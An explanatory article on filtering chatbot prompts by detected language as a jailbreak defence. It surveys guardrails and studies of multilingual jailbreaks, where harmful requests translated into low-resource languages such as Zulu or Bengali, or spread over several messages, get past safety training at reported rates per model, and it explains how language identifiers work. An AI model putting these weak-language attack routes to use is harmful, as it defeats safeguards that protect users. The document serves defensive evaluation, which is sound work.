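# Filtering prompts by detected language as a defence against jailbreaks

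## What is a language filter, and where does it sit?

A language filter is software that identifies the language of a prompt before it reaches a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. If the language is not on the operator's list of allowed languages, the filter blocks or flags the prompt. Some operators use these filters to defend chatbots against manipulation. One example is *Language Scanner*, a component from the AI security company Protect AI. Its documentation cites attacks written in different languages as a reason to use it.

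### Safety training, jailbreaks and guardrails

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, after which it can produce harmful answers as fluently as helpful ones. They then give it safety training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups this method with other safety fine-tuning as ways to improve how a model refuses. The trained model tends to refuse harmful requests, but no separate component enforces this, and a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get around it.

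A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its safety training should make it refuse. Some organisations use the word more loosely. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using published government guidance. *GOV.UK Chat*, DSIT's public record of the system, defines jailbreaking as getting any output from the chatbot beyond its intended use, which would include getting it to write a love poem.

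Operators who do not want to rely on safety training alone add guardrails, which are software outside the model that checks prompts or answers and can block, change or flag them. Unlike safety training, a guardrail leaves the model itself unchanged (Lee, 2025, *MrGuard*). That matters to anyone who rents a model from another company. The GOV.UK Chat team, for example, runs Anthropic's models without any further training of its own, so any protection it adds has to sit outside the model. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts guardrails by whether they act before the model runs, as a language filter does, while it runs, or after it has answered.

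The most common guardrail is a safety classifier, a model that judges whether a text is harmful or an attack. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023, when its developers trained a language model to sort prompts and answers by type of risk. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes a recent version, Llama Guard 4, which labels text as safe or unsafe and gives a category of harm. The developers' notes in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describe a simpler jailbreak checker, which sends the user's question to a language model and gets back a pass or a fail.

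A safety classifier that relies on keywords catches many harmful prompts but also refuses innocent questions that use the same words, while a lenient one lets attacks through. Using several protections together helps, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on both prompts and answers, though attackers still succeed at a high rate. A language filter can be added to these protections.

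It is a very different layer from a safety classifier, though. A language filter judges which language a text is in and never whether the text is harmful. Wang and colleagues give a formal definition of a successful jailbreak that makes the difference easy to see. Let $P$ be the prompt, $R$ the model's answer and $G$ the attacker's harmful goal. Against a guardrail that inspects prompts, the attack succeeds when

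$$\text{Assess}(P) = \text{allow} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}$$

The first condition means that the guardrail allows the prompt, and the second means that the answer serves the harmful goal. A safety classifier is meant to refuse prompts that would lead to harmful answers. A language filter sets $\text{Assess}(P) = \text{allow}$ whenever the identified language of $P$ is on the list, regardless of $R$ and $G$. An English-only filter therefore allows a harmful request in English and blocks a harmless question in Portuguese.

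Checking a prompt's language against a list can only block a group of prompts that may contain some attacks. It cannot identify attacks or "assess the authenticity of the language used", although Protect AI describes its scanner as a tool for both. The operator of a language filter deliberately associates certain languages with attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* treats a similar association as a defect in safety classifiers. If the training examples present a language or script mainly as an attacker's disguise, the classifier may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of an attack.

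### The path of one prompt

Suppose a shop runs an English-only customer-service assistant, and a customer writes it a full sentence in Portuguese asking when a parcel will arrive. The shop's system has five stages, each with a counterpart in real products.

The prompt first goes through language identification, which automatically labels a text with its language. The identifier gives each candidate language a confidence score between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.97 for Portuguese and 0.02 for Galician, a close relative. The shop has set a threshold, the score above which the filter acts on a label, and Portuguese is well above it. If no language reaches the threshold, the prompt counts as unclassified text, and the filter either lets it through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed), depending on what the shop chose in advance. Some products get the language from somewhere other than the text.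 In one of Microsoft's tools for building chatbots, the assistant starts in the language of the customer's browser or app, or in its own primary language if it doesn't support that one. The operator can infer little from such a setting about the language of the next prompt.

The filter then checks the shop's list of supported languages. The list contains only English, so the filter blocks the question. The operator's settings determine what the customer sees. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, has a stock "Unsupported language reply" that an operator can turn into a menu of supported languages. Microsoft warns users of its Copilot assistant that they can get an unsupported-language message even when the interface is in their own language. With the security software documented in CrowdStrike's *Prompt Rules*, the operator can write the message or block the prompt without showing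 a pop-up in the user's browser.

A prompt blocked at this stage usually goes no further. CrowdStrike notes that a blocking action can stop the remaining checks from running, which saves time but means that no safety classifier checks the customer's question about a parcel. The customer has reason to be annoyed, but the filter worked as the shop intended. A false block, by contrast, occurs when the filter blocks a prompt in a supported language, such as an English question that the identifier mistook for Portuguese.

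If the shop had set its filter to flag the question and let it continue, the question would have gone next to the safety classifier, which should label a question about a parcel as safe. If the classifier wrongly labelled it unsafe, the customer would see a refusal. *Content Safety*, NVIDIA's guide to the safety checks in its guardrail toolkit, gives the default English wording as "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." The toolkit can also identify the customer's language, but only to choose the language of the refusal. It has refusals ready in nine languages, and Portuguese is not one of them, so this customer would get the English one.

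The model then writes a reply, which might be in Portuguese or English. Its safety training might instead make it refuse in its own words. In some systems, another step decides what kind of reply to attempt. GOV.UK Chat, for example, sorts questions into types such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that government guidance can answer, and chooses its response accordingly.

Last, a guardrail checks the answer before the user can read it. GOV.UK Chat sends the draft to a language model along with a set of numbered rules, and gets back the numbers of any rules that the draft breaks. If the draft fails, the user sees a stock reply instead. According to the GOV.UK team's design record, *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but chose a single general message for the first version.

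The reply at the list check is probably the most useful of these to an honest customer, provided that the shop has written a clear one, because it explains what to change. A refusal from the classifier or the answer check gives a person with a harmless question very little guidance.

### Blocking, flagging and routing

A filter can flag a prompt in an unlisted language instead of blocking it, which means recording the prompt for review and letting it continue. CrowdStrike's software offers this for languages as a "Report" action. It also has a mode that turns every block into an alert, so an operator can see what the rules would have stopped before they affect any user. Flagging does not protect the conversation in progress, and it is useful only if someone reads the record afterwards.

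Routing sends the prompt to a person or system better equipped to handle it. Helpshift, whose support assistants serve video-game players, lets an operator pass a conversation in an unsupported language to a human after a fallback message. An operator can also route prompts to a second safety classifier that covers more languages. PolyGuard, one of the classifiers in *SalamahBench*, covers 17 languages, and an English-only operator could send it only the prompts that the operator's usual classifier is likely to misjudge. With routing, a harmless question in Portuguese may still get an answer.

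NeuralTrust, another security vendor, offers a milder alternative. When its validator detects a prompt in the wrong language, it adds a short instruction asking the model to respond in the right one and lets the prompt through. This keeps the conversation in one language but does little against a jailbreak, because the attacker's full text still reaches the model. NeuralTrust advises operators to combine the tool with other safety checks.

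### Allowed languages and banned languages

An operator can give the filter either an allow list, which names the only languages that may pass, or a ban list, which names the languages to block. CrowdStrike offers both, under the labels "Block all except" and "Block".

An allow list blocks any language that the operator never thought about, while a ban list lets it in. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), a study of which languages models can really handle, uses a collection of 203 languages, including English. Restricting a chatbot to English within that collection takes one entry on an allow list or 202 on a ban list. A ban list suits an operator who has seen abuse in a particular language and wants to stop it without affecting users of other languages. It is a weak general defence, because an attacker needs only one language that the operator forgot.

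Unclassified text passes a ban list because it has no label that could match an entry. An allow list blocks it for the same reason, unless the operator makes an exception.

### Three reasons to run the same filter

Two operators can run identical filters for quite different purposes, and only one of those purposes has anything to do with jailbreaks.

Many operators simply want to limit a product to languages in which someone has tested it. Microsoft's standard for a supported language in Copilot includes broad testing of output quality. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* distinguishes languages for which AWS has tuned and tested the underlying models from those for which it has only tested them. AWS describes its guardrails as "ineffective" in unsupported languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* separates the languages a model lists as supported when asked, those in which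 it can produce recognisable text, and those in which it can do useful work reliably, and warns that the three can differ sharply. An operator that copies its list from the model's own answer may therefore be allowing languages in which nobody has checked the output.

Other operators want conversations that their staff can review. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the chatbot's developers read conversation logs to find failures, and how automated monitoring refers possible safety problems to people. The developers do not present this as a reason to restrict languages, but reviewers elsewhere who read only English would struggle to do the same with logs in Thai. Blocking other languages would spare them those logs, but there are less restrictive options. Sher's *Set up Fin AI Agent's multilingual support* explains two that the software company Intercom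 offers in its support assistant. One is a rule that makes the assistant always answer in English, whatever language the customer uses, and the other is automatic translation of customers' messages for staff.

The remaining purpose is to stop attacks. An operator who filters for this reason is claiming that people will attempt jailbreaks in the blocked languages and that some of those attempts would otherwise work. The claim is plausible. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that existing guardrails catch a smaller share of attacks when Southeast Asian languages are added to English in the test, and safety training is often weaker in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training models. But a shop whose filter keeps every conversation in well-tested, reviewable English has not yet shown that the filter stops any jailbreaks. To show that, the shop would need to know how many attacks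 in the blocked languages would have got past its classifier and its model, and how many of the attackers would have tried again in English.

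## Why might blocking a language stop a jailbreak?

A model may refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English, and the operator's safety classifier may also recognise harm less reliably in those languages. If the model would answer a harmful request and the classifier would miss it, a filter that blocks the language stops an attack that would otherwise have worked. Developers train the model and the classifier on different data, so either weakness can exist without the other.

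### The gap in the model

A model is first trained on text in many languages, and it often learns to follow instructions even in languages with little text online, such as Zulu. Its safety training, however, uses mostly English examples. As a result, the model can answer in languages that its safety training hardly covered, which Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) call "mismatched generalization" in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*.

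A language is most useful to an attacker when the model writes it well but often fails to refuse harmful requests in it. If the model knows almost no Zulu, it can't give a useful harmful answer in Zulu. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that answers to malicious requests in lower-resource languages were more often harmful but also less relevant to the request.

More safety examples in more languages should help, but may not be enough. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and lists two shortages behind the weaker safety in these languages. Developers have too few comparisons of answers by native speakers for safety training, and too little text for pretraining. The second shortage is harder to fix because refusals learned in English transfer poorly to a language the model barely represents.

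### The gap in the safety classifier

A safety classifier learns from texts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. Many of these texts were originally written in English, and developers often machine-translate them to extend a classifier to other languages. Qwen3Guard's developers say it covers 119 languages, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual data used to train such classifiers relies substantially on machine-translated English.

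Translation can remove what made a text harmful, and it can't supply insults, threats and slang that exist only in the target language. LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added naively translated training data, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. The classifier, trained on local examples, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks.

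The review also reports that SEALGuard, the classifier for Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over Llama Guard. Its developers had trained it on 266,000 local and translated prompts in nine languages. The figure therefore measures the benefit of training for exactly these languages as well as Llama Guard's weakness.

Another comparison in the review found that, for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English before classifying it worked better than giving the original to a multilingual classifier. The harm was evidently still recognisable after translation, so the multilingual classifiers probably missed it because they handled the original language poorly. These tests covered toxic text such as insults, however, and a classifier might do better or worse on requests for dangerous instructions.

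The two gaps multiply. Let $m_L$ be the share of harmful requests in language $L$ that the classifier misses, and $u_L$ the share of those missed requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. An attack then succeeds at the rate

$$s_L = m_L \times u_L$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Zulu, and that the model answers 5% of the missed requests in English and 20% in Zulu. Attacks then succeed 0.5% of the time in English and 8% in Zulu. Either gap alone would make attacks in Zulu four times as likely to succeed as attacks in English, and together they make them sixteen times as likely.

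Blocking Zulu would stop the 8%, but an attacker who speaks English can try again in English. Against that attacker, the filter helps only if $s_L$ is higher than the English rate. The evaluations below tested models without an operator's classifier in front of them, so they come closest to measuring $u_L$.

### Translated requests in 2023

Yong and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, machine-translated them into twelve languages and translated the answers back into English. They sorted the answers by whether they engaged with the request, refused it, or were too unclear to tell. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and with 79% in a group of four low-resource languages.

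For the 79% figure, a request counted as successful if it worked in any one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, so each request had four chances, compared with one in English. The success rate was 53% in Zulu alone and 16% in Guarani alone. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds of the answers were unclear, often because GPT-4 identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it.

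None of the other eight languages worked on more than 14% of requests, and Italian, at 0.6%, was slightly safer than English. An operator therefore had a reason to block Zulu but almost none to block Italian. The benefit of blocking any language was also limited, because one publicly available jailbreak prompt worked on 56% of the same requests in English.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on MultiJail, a new collection of 315 requests, each in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A language model labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Both models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the English requests, and harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

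As in the GPT-4 study, the rates rose when an attacker could choose among languages. With the whole set available, ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer to a translated request 45% of the time and GPT-4 did so 27% of the time. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues added a malicious instruction in English to the translated requests, and the average unsafe rates reached 81% for ChatGPT and 41% for GPT-4. Because this test combined translation with an attack prompt, it is weak evidence of what translation achieves alone.

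### Plain translation against newer models

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) conclude that translating a harmful request is no longer enough to jailbreak most models reliably. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They used the 47 MultiJail requests that remained after they discarded weaker translations, and labelled the answers themselves. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili.

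They present this as a large improvement on the 83% that Deng and colleagues measured in Swahili in 2023, but the comparison doesn't hold. With plain translation, ChatGPT's rate in 2023 was 45% even when an attacker could use any language in the set, so 83% for Swahili alone must come from the test with the added English instruction.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) provides better evidence of improvement because it uses the same 520 AdvBench requests as Yong and colleagues. In Bengali, GPT-4 engaged with 13% of the requests in 2023, while GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.8%. The two studies used different judges, and developers may have trained newer models on such a well-known collection, but a fall of that size is hard to attribute to the judging alone.

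Atil and colleagues also used 200 requests from another collection, HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to requests with no added jailbreak technique.

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
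| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |

Blocking Bengali could stop many plain translated requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but it wouldn't help an operator running Claude Sonnet 4, because that model was safer in Bengali than in English. Llama and Qwen are open models, which anyone can download and run. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that translated requests also worked better on other open models, succeeding 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals on Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models.

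The gap can disappear in stronger and more recent models, at least in tests of better-resourced languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores in English with scores across four languages, on a scale where 1 is safest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. The twelve models that scored below 1.00 lost 0.03 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Results from four languages can't establish that a model is safe in the hundreds of others an allow list would block, but they do show that a gap found in an older model may not exist in its successor.

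### Longer conversations and human translators

Marx and Dunaiski had far more success when they spread a request over several messages. They translated 55 English conversations that had already worked as jailbreaks and replayed them on the seven models. The harmful-answer rate averaged 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The comparison favours English, because people had developed the conversations in English and the collection kept only successful ones. Still, a filter that allowed only English would have let through the most successful version of this attack.

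Native speakers then corrected the machine-translated opening message for three of the models and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's answers. The success rate rose by 12.3 percentage points in Xhosa, to 58%, and by 12.7 points in Zulu, to 62%.

The paper's conclusion gives these gains as 28.6% and 30.6%, which match neither the percentage-point gains in its results nor the relative increases, which would be about 27% and 26%. The lower percentage-point figures also appear in the abstract and are the better ones to use.

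Marx and Dunaiski attribute the gains to better translation, but success in English also rose by 15 points without any translation. The freedom to adapt the conversation probably explains much of the improvement in every language. The samples were also small, with nine Xhosa and eleven Zulu conversations per model, and individual Zulu speakers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%. The result gives operators a reason not to rely on machine-translated tests alone. A low success rate in Zulu may result from a poor translation and an inflexible script, and a determined Zulu speaker may do much better.

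### What 79 languages add

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and found much higher rates of unsafe answers than Marx and Dunaiski's single-request test. Among requests that a model had answered safely in English, the mean rate of unsafe answers in the other languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model. The study covered 210,000 pairs of a model and a prompt, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*. Migone is a vice-president at Welo Data, a vendor that has used the findings in its publicity.

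The measure is a conditional probability:

$$b_L = P(\text{unsafe in } L \mid \text{safe in English})$$

Counting only requests that got a safe answer in English excludes those the model would have complied with anyway, which isolates what a change of language might add. But it also excludes every request that the model complied with in English and refused in the other language. The measure therefore can't show that the model is less safe in English, and it can be high even when the model is equally safe in both languages.

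A model might give unsafe answers to 20% of requests in every language, with the requests chosen at random each time. Of the requests it refused in English, it would answer 20% in Swahili, so $b_L$ would be 20% even though its overall rates in the two languages are identical. It would also answer 20% of those refused requests if the attacker repeated them in English.

For an attacker who starts in English and then switches languages, $b_L$ is a reasonable measure of the chance of success after the switch. The value of blocking that second attempt is $b_L$ minus the success rate of another attempt in English, so an operator needs both numbers.

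Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, but the order of the families by risk was confounded with translation quality, and some translations had degenerated into broken text. This is a reason for caution about banning those families. The order also differed between models, and those differences remained after every control. The ranking of the models was unstable, and nine of the ten changed places when the same answers were conditioned on English in three different ways. An operator shouldn't choose a model, or decide that one needs a filter, based on its place in such a ranking.

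### Models that fail more often in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested for the opposite pattern and found it. They ran each MultiJail request ten times on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, collecting 1.9 million answers in the ten languages. Each configuration was a model with particular sampling settings, which control how much its answers vary. GPT-5.2 graded the answers on a scale from safe refusal to unsafe compliance. When the grades were reduced to safe or unsafe, it agreed with human graders on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300 answers.

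Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Because one model can supply several configurations, far fewer than 22 models behaved this way. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali, and its versions without a separate reasoning step did so for 35% and 19%. GPT models often showed the more familiar pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

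An English-only filter in front of one of those Grok models would block requests in the languages the model handled better and allow them in English, where it failed most. The filter might still stop an attacker who speaks only Bengali, but one who can switch to English would be more likely to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues checked the result on a second collection, XSafety, and again found 22 configurations that were weakest in English, this time out of 53. The reversal therefore seems real, but the 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. An operator can't assume that a model family has the same weak languages under every set of requests.

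They also used a statistical method from educational testing to separate the possible causes. In their model, the chance that model $j$ answers request $i$ safely in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(A - D)\big)$$

where $A = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}$ is the model's ability to stay safe in that language and $D = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$ is the difficulty of doing so.

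The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. In $A$, $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety and $\delta_{jL}$ is the adjustment for that language. The three parts of $D$ are $\beta_i$ for the request in English, $\gamma_L$ for the language as a whole, and $\tau_{iL}$ for that request in that language. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ is larger for requests that sharply distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

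A filter can act only on a whole language, but $\tau_{iL}$ varies between requests in the same language. After allowing for the general effect of the language, Zhang and colleagues found additional difficulty in 44% of the Javanese requests they compared and 34% of the Swahili ones, against 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest request-specific gaps clustered in subjects such as theft and weapons. A filter that blocks Javanese to stop those requests also blocks every Javanese request the model would have handled safely.

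### Garbled answers and broken translations

Some of the disagreement between these evaluations comes from how they treat answers that make no sense. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that models that refused up to 69% of harmful prompts in English refused as few as 0% in Yoruba, because they didn't understand the Yoruba prompts. An evaluator who counted every answer without a refusal as a successful attack would conclude that the models were very unsafe in Yoruba, while one who counted every harmless answer as safe would conclude that they were very safe.

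*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines why smaller models gave non-harmful answers to translated requests in six languages, and attributes between 20% and 46% of those answers to misunderstanding. A model that misunderstands harmful requests may become more dangerous as its language skills improve, even if its safety training stays the same.

Yong and colleagues put unclear answers in a separate category. Marx and Dunaiski did the same, and found that language affected how often a model produced irrelevant or meaningless text. They found no statistically significant effect on whether a single translated request produced a harmful answer, but with only 47 requests they could easily have missed a modest one. In Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of the 79-language study, an automated grader labelled each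 answer safe or unsafe. Welo Data reports that the grader agreed closely with human experts, but it had no separate label for garbled answers.

However, garbled answers don't explain why Grok was less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers for incomprehension and found it in 2.2% of cases. After they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than each low-resource language.

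Even a fluent answer can look safer than it is if the test cuts it short. Text in many scripts takes more tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes, to express the same content. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that a limit of 768 tokens truncated more answers outside English, which lowered their scores for specific and convincing harmful content. The limit affected refusals much less, since they usually come in the first few sentences.

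Poor translation of the prompt causes similar trouble before the model answers. In MultiJail, "hot-wire a car" was mistranslated as "warm a car", and helping with the second request is not a safety failure. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among their most extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in their request-specific gaps. Marx and Dunaiski, by contrast, call translation quality the critical factor. They studied Xhosa and Zulu, where machine translation was weakest, and used long conversations, in which errors can accumulate. Both findings could be right for the languages and attacks tested.

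The selection of translations also helps explain why Marx and Dunaiski found low rates for single requests while Migone found much higher ones. Marx and Dunaiski kept only translations that scored more than one standard deviation above the average for their language on three quality measures. Migone covered 78 low-resource languages, including some with badly broken translations, and excluded requests that had failed in English. The two studies also tested different sets of models.

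An operator deciding whether to block Swahili therefore needs to test the model it runs, with its own classifier in place. The test should count only understandable, harmful answers as successes and give the attacker as many attempts in English as in Swahili. If attacks still succeed clearly more often in Swahili, blocking it could stop some jailbreaks, provided that the filter can recognise the language.

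## How does software identify the language of a prompt?

Language identification software uses a text's script, character sequences and words to identify its language. The task has been easy for decades for long documents in European languages. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) quotes a 2005 article that called it "a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction". Researchers have since turned to harder cases, such as rare languages, closely related languages and short texts, and a single chat message can combine all three.

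### Checking the script

The simplest method checks only which script the characters belong to. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also records its script, so a few lines of code can count the Latin, Thai or Bengali characters in a prompt. This needs no training data, and for some scripts it is enough to identify the language. For example, a message in Hangul is almost certainly Korean.

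A script check can't separate languages that share a script. Zulu uses the same Latin letters as English, so the check can't tell *Ngiyabonga kakhulu* ("thank you very much") from an English sentence. It also can't tell Hindi from Marathi, because both use Devanagari. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested identifiers on 1,940 combinations of language and script, of which 1,700 used Latin letters, 70 Cyrillic, 38 Arabic script and 32 Devanagari.

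An English-only filter that checked only the script would therefore stop ordinary Bengali and Telugu prompts, which several Llama and Qwen models handled badly in the tests described above. It would let through prompts in Zulu and Swahili, and Bengali typed in Latin letters.

### Words and character sequences

When languages share a script, the software has to look at what the characters spell. Common words are strong clues. For example, "is" is *hai* in Hindi and *āhe* in Marathi. But a word list will miss many of the words in a real message because they are rare or misspelled, or have an unusual ending.

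Character sequences fill much of this gap. Researchers call a run of *n* characters an n-gram, so "parcel" contains the 3-grams "par", "arc", "rce" and "cel". Languages use these sequences at very different rates. English has many words with "th" or "ing", while many Zulu words begin with "ngi". Misspelled words and words new to the software still contain some of the sequences typical of their language. Identifiers adopted character n-grams early, and *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) lists several recent systems that still rely on them.

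### How fastText chooses a label

fastText is an open-source text classifier from 2017. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, call it the de facto standard for sorting very large text collections by language.

The software breaks a text into words and character sequences, called features. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each feature, then averages the vectors. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) describes an identifier built this way, with sequences of two to five characters and vectors of 256 numbers.

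Each language has its own list of weights, one for each entry in the average vector. fastText multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results to get a score for the language. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which a filter can use as confidence scores. During training, the software adjusts the vectors and weights so that the correct language tends to get a high probability.

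Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *MaskLID*, write out the calculation. With the score on a line of its own, it is

$$z_c = \mathbf{b}_c \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{x}_t$$

$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $s$ is the text, $\mathbf{x}_1$ to $\mathbf{x}_T$ are the vectors of its $T$ features, $\mathbf{b}_c$ holds the weights for language $c$, and $N$ is the number of languages the identifier can detect.

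Suppose a customer writes *bom dia*, Portuguese for "good morning", and the identifier covers only Portuguese, Spanish and English. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses vectors of two numbers instead of 256 and only three features of the text, which are the words *bom* and *dia* and the letter sequence "ia". The invented weights are (2, 0) for Portuguese, (1, 1) for Spanish and (−1, 1) for English.

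| | Vector | Portuguese | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *bom* | (4, −1) | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| *dia* | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "ia" | (1, 3) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average, giving the score $z$ | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| $e^z$ | | 54.6 | 20.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability | | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |

The identifier labels the text Portuguese with a confidence score of 0.73. Almost all of the evidence comes from *bom*, since the other two features slightly favour Spanish. Word order makes no difference, because an average doesn't depend on order.

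### A transformer and a tokenizer

LLM Guard, the toolkit that contains Protect AI's Language Scanner, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. *ONNX version of papluca/xlm-roberta-base-language-detection*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the model as a version of XLM-RoBERTa with further training to identify 20 languages. XLM-RoBERTa had already been trained on text in many languages. Unlike fastText, the model processes words in relation to their neighbours. It condenses the text into one vector, which a final layer turns into a score for each language.

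The original model's page on Hugging Face reports tests on 500 texts per language, with perfect scores for languages including Swahili, Urdu and Chinese. Dataloop's *Xlm Roberta Base Language Detection*, a third-party summary, gives an average accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 98.5% for an older identifier called langid. The test was easy because every text was in one of the 20 languages.

UniLID, the identifier that Meister and colleagues propose, divides a text into tokens, as a language model does. All languages share one vocabulary of tokens, but UniLID learns a separate probability for each token in each language. Given a text, it finds the most probable way of dividing it up in Portuguese, then in Spanish, and so on. It multiplies the token probabilities together and picks the language with the largest product:

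$$p(s \mid \ell) \approx \max_{v_1 \ldots v_M = s}\; \prod_{m=1}^{M} \phi_\ell(v_m)$$

where $\phi_\ell(v_m)$ is the probability of token $v_m$ in language $\ell$. If *bom* and *dia* have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.003 in Portuguese, and 0.00002 and 0.001 in Spanish, the products are 0.000006 and 0.00000002, so the text is 300 times as probable in Portuguese. These numbers are invented too.

UniLID has a separate set of probabilities for each language, so a developer can add a language without retraining the others, and needs little text to do it. With five training examples for each of 235 languages, UniLID reached 69% accuracy, compared with 11% for fastText. With 500 examples each, the gap shrank to about one percentage point.

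### Coverage, speed and accuracy

Evaluations usually report two measures. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of texts given a label that really are in that language, with recall $R$, the share of the language's texts that get the right label:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The false-positive rate for a language is the share of texts in other languages that the software wrongly labels as that language. For an English-only filter, this is the share of non-English prompts that pass as English. One minus the recall for English is the share of English prompts that the filter fails to identify as English.

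Meister and colleagues compared language identifiers on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) and on FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated sentences from Wikimedia projects. The table gives averages over 366 labels for UDHR and 190 for FLORES-200, with false positives expressed per 100,000 texts in other languages.

| Identifier | UDHR F1 | UDHR false positives | FLORES-200 F1 | FLORES-200 false positives |
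|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GlotLID | 0.871 | 13.7 | 0.968 | 13.5 |
| fastText, newly trained | 0.855 | 18.7 | 0.938 | 23.8 |
| UniLID | 0.856 | 15.2 | 0.931 | 28.3 |

GlotLID is a fastText model, so its lead over the newly trained fastText model comes from its training data and settings. UniLID was about as good as fastText on languages in Latin script but worse in every other script. In Greek script, for example, its F1 was 0.68, against 0.93 for fastText. UniLID's developers attribute this to a token vocabulary learned mostly from text in Latin script.

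These scores are comparable only within one study. In their own 2023 evaluation, Kargaran and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.75 for GlotLID on UDHR. The score above is different, probably because the test texts, languages counted and model versions were not the same.

An average over hundreds of languages can also hide how well an identifier handles the language that matters most to an operator. For English alone, GlotLID scored an F1 of 0.85 on UDHR, while an early version of OpenLID, another fastText identifier, scored 0.43.

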